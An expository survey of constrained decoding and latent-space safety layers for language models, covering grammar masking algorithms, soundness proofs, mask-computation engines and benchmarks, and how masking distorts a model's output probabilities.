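# Constrained decoding and latent-space safety layers for language models: mechanisms, guarantees and failure modes

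## How a language model writes, and where a constraint can be placed

A large language model is a program that extends a text one small piece at a time until it produces a marker that means "stop". Developers shape what a model writes mostly through training, which adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Constrained decoding and latent-space safety layers leave the weights unchanged and act while the model is writing. Constrained decoding forbids some of the possible next pieces, such as those that would break the syntax of a database query. A latent-space safety layer changes the numbers that the model computes internally as it produces each piece, to keep them in a region that a rule, usually learned from examples, classifies as safe.

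Software engineers took up constrained decoding because other programs have to read what the model writes, and one missing quotation mark can make the whole output useless. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) points out that careful prompting makes such mistakes rarer but cannot rule them out. Latent-space safety layers were developed in response to deliberate attacks. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that models with safety training still give harmful answers to prompts crafted to extract them.

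Retraining a model to behave better is expensive and slow, and Princis, Sharma and David (2025) add in *TreeCoder*, a framework for constraining generated code, that retraining offers no guarantee. An operator can add, alter or remove a run-time layer without touching the model. People can also inspect these layers, to varying degrees. Anyone can read a grammar or a list of banned phrases, and TreeCoder keeps its rules separate so that a user can see which one an output broke. If a safety layer's boundary is itself a small neural network, an operator can log every correction, but nobody can read the boundary the way one reads a grammar. A mask restricts what a model can output, so its guarantee still holds when the model is changed, an advantage that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Decode-Time Grammars*. A layer that edits a model's internal numbers is specific to that model. *DIAL*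 (2026), a method for adjusting how strongly a model follows an instruction, trains a separate add-on for each model.

### One step of generation

Suppose the prompt is "Once upon a". A tokenizer first splits it into tokens, chunks of text that are often shorter than a word, from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Each token has an identifying number, which the model replaces with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows these steps using lines from Dante.

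The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe two blocks in each layer. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block processes each position by itself. Both blocks add their result to the vector that came in. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole layer in one line:

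$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feed-forward}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, the vector for one token position after layer $\ell$. For example, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers. The last position matters most for predicting the next token because only its hidden state is computed from the entire text so far.

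After the final layer the model rescales the last position's hidden state and multiplies it by a large table of numbers, the unembedding matrix. Out comes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be any size, positive or negative, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w}}$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Pretend for a moment that the vocabulary has three tokens, "time", "midnight" and "dream", with logits 4, 2 and 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%.

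A decoding method then chooses one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after discarding all but the few most likely candidates. The chosen token is added to the text, and the next step begins. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens chosen at each step.

A constraint can be placed at two points in this loop. The first is the hidden state, where software can overwrite the vector between two layers so that every later layer computes on the altered version. The second is the token choice, after the model has produced its logits and before a token is drawn. Constraints on the token choice are easy to state because tokens are text. Changing the hidden state happens earlier and can shift the odds of every token at once, but someone first has to work out how a given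 vector relates to the words that will follow.

### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint sets a forbidden token's probability to zero, while a soft constraint only lowers it. Both can be applied as a penalty on the token's logit, infinite for a hard constraint and finite for a soft one. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) writes the hard constraint as a mask added to the logits, with 0 for each allowed token and minus infinity for each forbidden one. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, the forbidden tokens drop out of the softmax and the allowed tokens share all the probability. Masking "time" in the example above raises "midnight" to 73.1% and "dream" to 26.9%. Subtracting 3 from the logit of "time" instead lowers its probability from 84.4% to about 21%, so the model will still write "Once upon a time" roughly once in five attempts.

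OpenAI offers a soft constraint of this kind, a setting called logit bias that lets a programmer raise or lower any token's score on a scale from −100 to 100. On its help page, OpenAI describes −100 as strongly discouraging a token and warns that the word can still appear with different capitalisation or as a sequence of other tokens. Even an infinite penalty on the token would not prevent this, because many token sequences spell the same text. Bhat and colleagues give the example of "12", which a model can write as one token or as "1" followed by "2". A mask that enforces a rule about text must therefore track the text itself, however the model splits it into tokens.

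Prompting and training are soft constraints. They change how probable a bad continuation is but, as Zhang and colleagues observe, leave it possible. More surprisingly, editing the hidden state is also a soft constraint. Softmax gives every token with a finite logit a probability above zero, so no finite change to a vector can make a token strictly impossible. It can make the token very unlikely, and greedy decoding or a cut-off on unlikely candidates may then exclude it. How much this matters depends on the stakes. If a chat service handles a million requests and each has a one in ten thousand chance of going wrong, about a hundred will. That many failures is tolerable if each is an unwanted adjective, but less so if each is a mistaken payment.

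### Directions, half-spaces and projections

Latent-space methods use a small amount of geometry, which is the same in two dimensions as in 4,096. A vector of two numbers can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. A direction is an arrow, usually of length 1. In this field, the word mostly means an arrow associated with a behaviour or concept, such as refusing a request. To find how far a vector $h$ extends along a direction $u$, we multiply their matching entries and add the results. This is the dot product, written $\langle u,h\rangle$.

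For example, if the direction is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the hidden state is $h = (1, -2)$, their dot product is $0.6 - 1.6 = -1$, so $h$ points slightly backwards along $u$. The points whose dot product with $u$ is at least 4 form a half-space, bounded by a straight line at right angles to $u$. If that half-space is the safe set, the region of vectors that a rule labels safe, then $h$ lies outside it because $-1$ is less than 4.

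Projection replaces a vector by the nearest one in a chosen region. For a half-space there is a formula:

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \tau - \langle u,h\rangle)\,u$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold, here 4. The shortfall is $4 - (-1) = 5$, so $h$ moves 5 units along $u$ and lands on $(4, 2)$, exactly on the line. The point $(5, 5)$ has a dot product of 7 and stays where it is. *DIAL* uses this formula inside a language model, with a new direction and threshold at every token. *PoSafeNet* (2026) derives a more general version for control systems, where the vector is a command to a machine and the half-space contains the commands that satisfy a safety condition. The appeal is the same in both settings: the correction is the smallest one that satisfies the inequality, and it costs almost nothing to compute.

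Some methods project onto a subspace instead. A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin. The points whose dot product with $u$ is zero form such a line, and the nearest of them to $h$ is $(1.6, -1.2)$. This projection removes a vector's component along $u$, so it changes every vector with a nonzero component in that direction, even if the vector would not have been considered unsafe. Safe sets can also have curved boundaries. Tran and colleagues, for example, train a neural network to define the boundary.

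### Soundness, completeness and distribution shift

A constraint is sound if every finished output satisfies the rule. It is complete if it blocks no output that satisfies the rule. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A mask that forbids everything is sound, because no output is ever finished, and a mask that allows everything is complete.

It is hard to make a constraint both sound and complete because it has to act before the text is finished. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a system for constraining generated programs, uses the example of writing a sum of odd integers with an even total. If the model has written "1+2", the last number is even but may be unfinished, since "1+221" is a correct answer. A complete constraint must therefore allow another "2". A sound constraint must keep even numbers out of the finished sum, and the natural point to do so is when the model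 proposes "+", which would end the number at 2. At every step, the constraint has to check whether the text can still be completed correctly.

*Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) shows that if a model that can fill in text out of order would have produced a valid output without a constraint, it produces the same output under a complete constraint. Soundness covers only finished outputs, and Zhang and colleagues state that a mask does not guarantee that the model will ever finish.

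When a constraint is learned from examples, distribution shift is a concern, meaning a difference between the inputs a method was built or tested on and those it receives in use. Tran and colleagues learn a boundary from responses labelled safe or unsafe, and they give every hidden state in a response the label of the whole response. A prompt unlike any in that collection can lead to hidden states in a region where no example helped place the boundary. A written grammar is less exposed, because an odd prompt may change which tokens a model prefers but not which ones the grammar allows after a given text. Written rules can still go out of date, for instance when someone renames a database column that a mask was meant to protect.

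### What a guarantee can be about

A shop might use a language model as its customer-service agent. The model chats with customers and can issue refunds by writing a short structured command that other software carries out. The shop wants no unauthorised refunds. A proof about this system could concern the string the model writes, the hidden states it computes while writing it, or the meaning and consequences of the text.

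A constraint can be placed on the string a model writes. For example, a sample rule from Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets a user named "refund-agent" process refunds of less than $500, and the system denies anything that no rule permits. A token mask could enforce this limit as the model writes the amount in the command, and the guarantee would hold for every prompt. AWS instead puts the check after the model, in a gateway that intercepts each command before it reaches the refund tool, because agents may misinterpret business rules or exceed their authority. The gateway can also use facts that are not in the text, such as who is logged in. Both arrangements would still allow a $480 refund to a customer who never returned the goods, and would allow two such refunds for the same order unless another rule prohibited it.

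To get a guarantee about the hidden state instead, the shop could train a classifier on old conversations to separate the hidden states of proper replies from those of improper ones, and then project every hidden state onto the proper side of the boundary. The projection ensures that the inequality holds, but whether the proper side contains only conversations without unauthorised refunds is an empirical question. Tran and colleagues say their own guarantees depend on the learned boundary capturing the intended property. The later layers might still turn a corrected vector into a promise of money, and the classifier might reject "I'm sorry, I can't refund this order" because it resembles other talk of refunds. The approach is still attractive because it applies to ordinary conversation, where no grammar separates good sentences from bad ones.

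Air Canada got into legal trouble over what its website chatbot said in ordinary conversation. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case, Jake Moffatt had booked a flight after a grandmother's death. The chatbot had suggested that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after flying, but Air Canada's staff later said that they could not. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate and awarded $650.88 in damages, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*. The dispute was about what the chatbot told a customer and involved no refund command, so a mask on refund commands would have had nothing to block. A hidden-state classifier would have helped only if it had learned this airline's policy on timing, because the false answer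 differed from the true one in little more than whether customers could apply after the flight.

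## Masking tokens so that every output fits a grammar

A grammar is a set of rules that determines whether a finished text is valid. A mask acts on unfinished text, so grammar masking lets the model add a token only if some continuation, possibly an empty one, would make the resulting text valid.

### The algorithm and its proof

Generation starts from an empty text and repeats four steps:

1. The model computes a logit for every token.
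2. A checker tests, for each ordinary token, whether the text so far plus that token is completable. The stop marker passes only if the text so far is already valid.
3. The mask removes every token that fails, and softmax shares the probability among the rest.
4. The decoder draws a token. The stop marker ends the output; any other token joins the text.

In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) separate the checker from the rest of the decoding loop, so the same loop works for any rule someone can build a checker for.

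The proof of soundness shows, by induction on the number of tokens written, that the text is completable at every step. The empty text is completable as long as the grammar allows at least one output. If the text is completable after $k$ tokens, it is also completable after $k+1$, because the decoder can draw only tokens with positive probability, and all of these have passed the test. The loop ends only with the stop marker, which passes only when the text is valid. Every finished output is therefore valid, regardless of the prompt or the model's weights.

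This argument relies on the checker being exact. If the checker allows a token it should block, the model can reach a dead end, where no continuation can complete the text. Decoding is no longer complete if the checker blocks a token it should allow. The loop also needs at least one allowed token with positive probability at every step. Park and colleagues ensure this by assuming that every single character is a token, so the vocabulary can spell any continuation. But if a decoder keeps only the most likely tokens before applying the mask, the mask may still block all of them.

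Nagy and colleagues prove that the last requirement, that the model may stop only when the text is valid, is enough to make the output sound. The check of the finished text must be correct, but the checker for unfinished text can be wrong. It also follows from the induction that the model does not get stuck before it reaches a valid text, though in practice this guarantee fails more often than soundness.

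### A vocabulary of nine tokens

Suppose a program accepts only the answers "yes" and "no", and the model's vocabulary consists of y, ye, yes, es, s, n, no, o and yo, plus the stop marker. The automaton has one state for each text that can occur along the way:

```
          y         e          s
 START ------> Y ------> YE ------> YES   (may stop)
   |
   |  n         o
   +------> N ------> NO                  (may stop)
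```

The automaton reads letters, so a token of several letters follows several arrows. A token passes if there is an arrow for each of its letters in turn. That gives these masks:

| Text so far | Tokens that pass | Tokens that fail |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | y, ye, yes, n, no | es, s, o, yo, stop |
| y | es | all others |
| ye | s | all others |
| yes | stop | all others |
| n | o | all others |
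| no | stop | all others |

The token "yo" fails at the start because no arrow labelled "o" leaves state Y. The model can write "yes" as the single token "yes", as "ye" and "s", or as "y" and "es", but not as three single letters, because the vocabulary has no token "e".

Suppose the model's first-step probabilities are 40% for "yo", 30% for "yes", 15% for "no", 5% for "y", 3% for "n" and 2% for "ye", with the remaining 5% spread over other tokens that, like "yo", fail the grammar check. The passing tokens total 55%. Dividing their probabilities by 0.55 gives "yes" 54.5%, "no" 27.3%, "y" 9.1%, "n" 5.5% and "ye" 3.6%. If the decoder draws "y", the next token must be "es", even if the model gave it a very low probability, which is one way masking can distort a model's probabilities. The final answer is "yes" with probability 67.3%, the sum for "yes", "y" and "ye", and "no" with probability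 32.7%.

If "es" is removed from the vocabulary, the letter "y" still begins a valid answer. A checker that considers only letters would therefore allow it, leaving the model with no valid next token. An exact checker must determine whether the available tokens can complete the text.

Real applications use the same kind of automaton with longer lists. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, build it for up to 100,000 permitted strings, enough for the 74,719 medical codes in the 2026 edition of ICD-10-CM or a large company's register of software tools. One permitted string may be the beginning of another, as "get" is of "get_user". After "get", the mask must allow both the stop marker and the tokens that continue the longer name.

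### From automata to parser stacks

A list of strings is a simple case of a regular expression, a pattern such as "one or more digits, then a full stop, then two digits". Software can turn any regular expression into a finite automaton. A finite automaton cannot match brackets nested to any depth, because it can track the depth only through its current state, and an automaton with a hundred states can distinguish at most a hundred depths. Most formats that programs exchange allow unlimited nesting, so a finite automaton cannot fully describe them. JSON, a common text format for data, allows lists inside lists, and the database language SQL allows queries inside queries.

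Context-free grammars describe such formats with rules that can refer to themselves. For example, a list is an opening bracket, some items separated by commas and a closing bracket, and an item may itself be a list. To check a text against these rules, a parser needs a stack, which is a pile of symbols that it can add to or remove from only at the top. In the simplest version, the parser adds a symbol for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. An automaton with a stack is called a pushdown automaton.

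After `[[1,2],[3`, two brackets are open. The tokens `]` and `]]` pass, while `]]]` fails, and so does the stop marker until both brackets are closed. The soundness proof still holds because it doesn't depend on how the checker works. Checking is harder than it was for "yes" and "no", however, because there are infinitely many possible stacks, so a table can no longer list a mask for each one in advance.

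### Tokens that do not line up with grammar symbols

In a programming language, a program called a lexer usually groups characters into symbols such as names, numbers and operators, and the grammar specifies how those symbols may be ordered. A language model's tokens come from a different procedure, which merges frequent sequences of characters, so they don't always match the grammar's symbols. One token may be half of a variable name, and another may contain a label's closing quotation mark and the colon after it.

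Park and colleagues illustrate the problem with two symbols. B is an "a" followed by one or more b's, C is an "a" followed by one or more c's, and the grammar requires B and C to alternate, starting with B. Suppose the model has written "ab". The token "b" passes because it lengthens the B. The token "ac" passes because it ends the B and starts a C. The token "aba" fails because it would put a second B straight after the first. The token "a" could start either symbol, and it passes because a C would be legal. Park and colleagues' program, GreatGramma, works out in advance which sequences of symbols each token could produce from each state of the lexer.

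Lexers usually take the longest symbol that fits, so they read the `>>` at the end of Java's `List<List<T>>` as the bit-shift operator, where the grammar needs two separate closing brackets. GreatGramma has this fault too, but it did not appear in the tests because the Java grammar used there leaves out this syntax.

### Computing the mask in time

The most direct checker runs the parser on every token in the vocabulary at every step. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3's has about 262,000. Park and colleagues timed Outlines, an engine that checks tokens this way, on a Java grammar with Llama 3's vocabulary. It took 13.7 seconds per token, so a program of 500 tokens would take nearly two hours.

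Faster engines do most of the computation beforehand. They can arrange the vocabulary by spelling, so that rejecting "ab" also rejects every token that begins with "ab". They can group tokens that yield the same sequence of grammar symbols and run the parser once per group. They can also separate out the tokens whose legality can be decided from the top of the stack alone. In the list example, a comma may follow the 3 whatever is deeper in the stack, but `]]` is legal only if a second bracket is open. GreatGramma stores the results for tokens like the comma in a table and runs the parser only for the others. On the same Java grammar, it took 24.7 milliseconds per token, after 167 seconds of preparation.

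Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, eliminate the remaining parser runs. They prove that, for each token, a finite automaton can recognise exactly the combinations of lexer state and parser stack for which the token is legal. Their method, PSC, merges the automata for all tokens into one. At each step, this automaton reads the stack once and produces the mask for the whole vocabulary, so the lookup time does not depend on vocabulary size.

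The table gives the average time to compute one mask, in microseconds (millionths of a second).

| Engine | Java grammar (Li and colleagues) | JSON schemas (Li and colleagues) | List of 1,000 strings (Xu and Bouyarmane) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 309,514 | 26,258 | 5.8 |
| GreatGramma | 21,403 | 8,556 | – |
| LLGuidance | 1,352 | 73 | 85 |
| PSC | 2.4 | 2.3 | – |
| Trie automaton | – | – | 0.65 |

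A JSON schema specifies which fields a particular piece of JSON must contain. The two teams used different machines and vocabularies, so only figures within a column are strictly comparable. Even so, XGrammar's time varies by a factor of about 50,000 depending on the grammar, so calling an engine "fast" means little without specifying the grammar.

In Xu and Bouyarmane's set-up, the model takes about 10 milliseconds to compute each step. A single user would hardly notice an extra millisecond for masking, but a server computes each step for many users at once and needs a separate mask for each. With 256 simultaneous requests, their server answered 219 requests a second using the trie automaton and 7.5 using XGrammar, although part of that gap comes from how each engine connects to the server software. The trie automaton was also faster than the same server without any constraint, which answered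 104 requests a second, because the constrained model stopped as soon as it had named an item on the list, after 3.2 tokens on average instead of 8.7.

PSC gets its speed from preprocessing, which can take a lot of time and memory. With Llama 3's vocabulary, Li and colleagues needed 28 seconds and 3 gibibytes of memory for an average JSON schema, about eight minutes for Java, and 78 minutes and 255 gibibytes for SQL. Users can share the results, since they depend only on the grammar and the vocabulary. The method also requires a deterministic grammar, one that gives the parser at most one possible move at each step, but most programming languages have one.

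### Many token sequences for one text

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which always splits a given text the same way. That split is the text's canonical tokenisation. In the small example, it would be the single token "yes", and the other two ways of writing the word are non-canonical. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that the number of non-canonical tokenisations grows exponentially with the length of the text. They never appear in training, but *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that models still assign them some probability.

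The guarantee still holds, because the grammar applies to the text and "y" followed by "es" spells "yes". But each token the model generates becomes part of its input, and the model may do worse on unfamiliar input. In the example, 18% of the answers use a split that was absent from the training data. That figure comes from invented probabilities and is almost certainly far too high for a real model. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found that the canonical tokenisation is in practice the most likely one and carries nearly all of a text's probability.

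It is less clear how much harm an odd split does. *Broken Tokens?* gave models non-canonical versions of their input and found that the models were robust on ordinary tasks. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that this robustness depends on the language. An operator who doesn't want to rely on it can also forbid non-canonical splits, which in the example leaves only "yes" and "no" at the first step. Xu and Bouyarmane say that such a rule can be added to their automaton without changing the automaton. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* explores building the restriction into the model and then fine-tuning the model.

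### Models that fill in blanks

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in some of them in each round, in any order, rather than writing from left to right. The induction above relies on the text growing only at its right-hand end, which leaves no gaps for the checker to handle.

Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, use a two-character number to show why a separate mask for each position does not guarantee valid output. Both "1." and ".1" are valid numbers, so each mask must allow a full stop. A model that fills the two positions independently can then produce "..", which is not a number. If "1" and "." are equally likely in each position, this happens a quarter of the time.

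Their algorithm works backwards from the last position in the row and adds up, for each state of the automaton, the probability of all the valid ways to finish from there. It then draws the characters using these sums as weights. In the example, "11", "1." and ".1" each come out a third of the time and ".." never does. On 200 tasks in which a model had to write a call to a software function, the method more than doubled the running time when it processed the positions one after another. A version that repeatedly splits the row in half and processes the halves in parallel added only 4%.

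Every output satisfied its automaton, but this guarantees only the rules that the automaton encodes. For Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, Dang and Ermon's automaton encoded the arithmetic and the target, and the models solved every puzzle. For small Sudoku grids, it encoded only the layout and the given digits, because the rules about rows and columns would have made it exponentially larger. With this constraint, one model, Dream-7B, solved 92.4% of the grids, up from 36.4% without it.

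The algorithm does not cover context-free grammars, for which an exact check is harder. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* makes the check manageable by treating each gap as if it could hold any number of tokens. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error this misses. A model writing C code has produced `for (` followed by one blank, and proposes `)` for the position after the blank. The parentheses of a C `for` loop must contain two semicolons, which usually take two tokens. The checker accepts the proposal because it assumes the gap can hold both semicolons, but the single blank cannot, so the program can no longer be made valid.

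Zhang and colleagues' method, LAVE, fills the blanks with samples from the model's predictions and uses an ordinary parser to check whether any of the resulting texts can be completed validly. If at least one can, the proposal is accepted. Otherwise it is rejected, even though other samples might have worked. LAVE therefore occasionally rejects a valid proposal, while the earlier method accepts some invalid ones. In a trial on C++ programs with about a fifth of the tokens blanked out, ten samples were enough to find a workable filling in 98.1% of cases for one model and 97.3% for another. When the model keeps proposing tokens that fail, a recovery step uses a text that passed earlier so that generation can continue. Dang and Ermon object that no method of proposing and rejecting can guarantee a valid output within a fixed number of tries. This is correct, although LAVE brought the share of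 syntactically correct outputs to almost 100% in nearly every setting tested.

### Running out of room

The soundness proof shows that the text can be completed, but not that it can be completed within the token limit an operator sets. Completing it might take a thousand more tokens. In *Stay Within Your Bounds*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) ran five existing systems on 100 JSON tasks with a limit of 120 tokens, which they considered more than sufficient. Depending on the system and the model, 88% to 96% of the outputs were valid JSON.

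In *TruncProof*, Kato and Tarashima (2026) set a much tighter limit, 10% above the length of the reference answer. The three engines they tested then produced valid JSON in only 1% to 36% of cases, mainly because the models used their tokens on spaces and line breaks that make JSON easier to read. Telling the models in the prompt to leave these out helped only slightly.

A higher token limit repairs the syntax, but Collura and colleagues report that raising it from 120 to 4,096 tokens barely increased the share of outputs that matched the required schema. They attribute this to models that keep opening new lists and objects, which the grammar allows, without any signal for when to start closing them.

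The better remedy is a checker that also counts the remaining tokens. If the model in the small example has room for one token before the stop marker, the checker must reject "y" at the first step, even though it is completable, and allow only "yes" and "no". Kato and Tarashima calculate beforehand the minimum number of tokens each part of the grammar needs, and they mask any token after which the text could not be finished within the limit. All their outputs were valid JSON, at 1.4 to 3.9 milliseconds per token with ordinary greedy decoding. However, with greedy decoding only 21% of one model's answers and 2% of the other's matched the reference. Slower search methods, which compare many candidate outputs, raised these figures to as much as 58% and 41%.

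Collura and colleagues prove a stronger theorem for their own counting decoder. The first proof showed only that an output is valid if it finishes, while this one shows that the decoder always produces a valid output. Let $d$ be the length, in tokens, of the shortest completion that the checker has found. The proof shows that $d$ never exceeds the number of tokens left. If this holds at one step, choosing the first token of that completion reduces both numbers by one, so the bound still holds and at least one token always passes. When no tokens are left, $d$ is zero and the text is valid.

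The theorem requires a known completion that fits within the limit when decoding starts. If there is none, the decoder reports this instead of returning invalid text. The decoder also adds tokens from the automaton to the model's most likely tokens, because the only token that leads to a completion within the limit might otherwise be missing from the candidates. For SQL, calculating the distances took 3 hours and 40 minutes and covered queries nested up to three deep. The decoder has to calculate the distances for deeper queries during generation.

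### Dead ends, approximate checkers and bugs

For some rules, an exact checker is impossible. Nagy and colleagues constrain a model to write programs in a subset of TypeScript without type errors, such as using text where a number belongs. The unfinished line `1 + myString` looks like an error, but it can become `1 + myString.length`, which is valid because the length of a text is a number. It has been proven that no checker for this problem can pass every unfinished program that can be completed without type errors and block all the others. Theirs passes every program that can be completed and some that cannot. When the model reaches a dead end, the decoder goes back and tries another token. It checks the whole program before returning it, so any program it returns is correctly typed, but the search may run out of time and return nothing. The operator has to decide how the surrounding software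 handles that case.

Other checkers are approximate because exact checking is slow. Li and colleagues note that SynCode, a 2024 engine, checks only the first two grammar symbols of each token, so it lets some invalid tokens through.

Ordinary programming errors also cause failures. When Park and colleagues tried XGrammar on three programming languages in 2025, it could not process the Java grammar, and on Python and Go it crashed or went into an endless loop. SynCode blocked valid tokens in Go. The following year, Li and colleagues tested whether five engines would allow 1,000 real programs per language, feeding in each program token by token. Most scored above 99%. Formatron accepted only 67% of the SQL queries, apparently because it could not handle columns that a query renames, and LLGuidance rejected the Go grammar as too complex. PSC failed on about one program in a thousand in Go and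 SQL. Li and colleagues traced its errors to its lexer, which came from GreatGramma and assumes, among other things, that no character is split between two tokens.

The programming-language scores are limited evidence of safety because every test program was valid. An engine that allowed everything would have scored 100%, so the trial could detect only engines that block too much. For JSON, Li and colleagues also included 2,072 samples that an engine should reject, and there the four engines that completed the test scored between 99.6% and 100%.

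The grammar can be wrong too. Kato and Tarashima found that the JSON grammar in SynCode's experiments departed from the official standard. Li and colleagues found that SynCode's SQL grammar had no rule for the operator NOT in conditions, so even a flawless engine would have blocked a query that used NOT to find customers who had not paid.

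## What masking does to the model's probabilities and answers

The soundness proof establishes which texts a masked model can write, but not how often it writes each one. Masking can change these frequencies so much that most outputs are wrong, even though all of them are valid.

### Masking and conditioning

The simplest way to restrict a model to a grammar is to let it write freely, throw away any output that breaks the rules, and try again. This is rejection sampling. It preserves the odds between valid texts: if the model writes one valid text twice as often as another, it still does so once the invalid texts are gone. In the language of probability, the result is the model's distribution conditioned on validity. If $Z$ is the total probability of all valid texts, each valid text $x$ gets

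$$P(x \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{P(x)}{Z}$$

Masking throws away tokens instead of whole texts. Let $Z_t$ be the allowed mass at step $t$, meaning the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens before masking. The mask divides each permitted token's probability by $Z_t$. Since the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the divisors multiply too. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, derive the result for a valid text of $n$ tokens:

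$$P_{\text{mask}}(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n}$$

The two formulas have the same numerator, but conditioning divides every text's probability by the same number, while masking divides it by a number that depends on the text. The more probability the model gave to forbidden tokens along the way, the smaller this number is and the more masking raises the text's probability. Masking therefore favours texts that the model would probably not have completed without the mask, because it would have chosen a forbidden token partway through.

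Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, consider a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-digit string of 0s and 1s that begins with 1, 17 strings in all. Suppose the model always writes five digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so that each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32.

| String | Allowed mass at each step | Probability under masking | Probability under conditioning |
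|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 16 strings that begin with 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 |

The mask allows both digits at the first step, so half of all outputs begin with 0. After that 0, it allows only more 0s, so all of these outputs become 00000. The calculation gives the same result: the model's original probability for 00000 is 1/32, the probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step multiply to 1/16, and dividing the first by the second gives a masked probability of 1/2.

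In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) devised this grammar and tested it on Mixtral-8x7B with a prompt asking for a binary string that ends in 1. The model followed the prompt about 90% of the time without the mask, but only 30% of the time with it. The model gave 0 and 1 roughly equal probability as the first digit, and the grammar allows only 00000 after an initial 0, so every output that began with 0 failed to end in 1.

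### The quantity a mask leaves out

To reproduce conditioning one token at a time, a decoder would have to multiply each allowed token's probability by its future validity, which is the chance that the model would finish with a valid text if it wrote without constraints after that token, and then rescale. In the example, future validity is 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1. Each token has probability 1/2, so multiplying and rescaling gives the correct conditional probabilities, 1/17 and 16/17. Masking is equivalent to setting future validity to 1 for every allowed token. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that masking and conditioning agree at a given step exactly when future validity is the same for all the allowed tokens.

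Nie and colleagues measured the disagreement as a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is complete disagreement, and in the five-digit example it is 1/2 − 1/17, or about 0.44. For Qwen3-8B, restricted to JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. It stayed small for a permissive pattern, some a's followed by some b's, but reached 0.996 for balanced brackets up to 16 symbols long and three levels deep.

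The bracket figure is less serious than it looks. Without a mask, the model produced a valid bracket string in only about one of ten million attempts, so the conditioned distribution ranks texts that the model almost never produces. It isn't obvious that anyone should want to match that ranking. The JSON figures are more worrying because, in practice, people use masks for short JSON formats.

Exact future validity is impractical to compute in general. Nie and colleagues prove that computing it is #P-hard for context-free grammars, even for a trivial model that picks each token independently of the others. They show that a method for computing it could also count the strings of a given length that a grammar allows. #P is a class of counting problems, and computer scientists widely believe that the hardest of them have no fast algorithm. If that is true, no fast algorithm can compute future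 validity for every context-free grammar. Counting is easy for the deterministic grammars of most programming languages, but the language model is still an obstacle. As Park and colleagues point out, a neural network computes each token's probability from all the earlier tokens, so there is no shortcut for adding up the probabilities of the continuations. When the permitted texts are few enough to list, a program can add up their probabilities directly. Nie and colleagues did this for JSON formats that allow up to 2,000 strings, and the gap vanished.

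### Repairs that sample more

Rejection sampling has no bias, but it takes $1/Z$ attempts on average, which is fewer than two for the five-digit strings and ten million for the brackets.

Park and colleagues proposed ASAp, an algorithm that starts as ordinary masking and improves with each output. After finishing a text, it uses the probability that the mask removed at each step to lower its estimates of how likely each partial text is to end up valid. In the five-digit example, one draw of 00000 lowers the estimate for a first 0 from 1 to 1/16, and the next draw has the right odds. The estimates never fall below the true values, and Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to those values as samples accumulate.

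ASAp can converge slowly, however. Özgü and colleagues ran it for 100 samples on each of 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. On 11 of them, its distribution was still further from the target than plain masking's, and it took 16.6 seconds per output, compared with 3 for masking. On a full SQL grammar, a single output took about 84 minutes. The estimates also depend on the prompt, so ASAp has to build them again for each new request.

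In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2025) accept some distortion in return for speed. They treat masking and ASAp as versions of one algorithm that differ in how far they back up after an error. Masking backs up to just before the offending token, and ASAp backs up to the beginning of the text. The new method backs up to a randomly chosen point, most often a recent token where the model was undecided.

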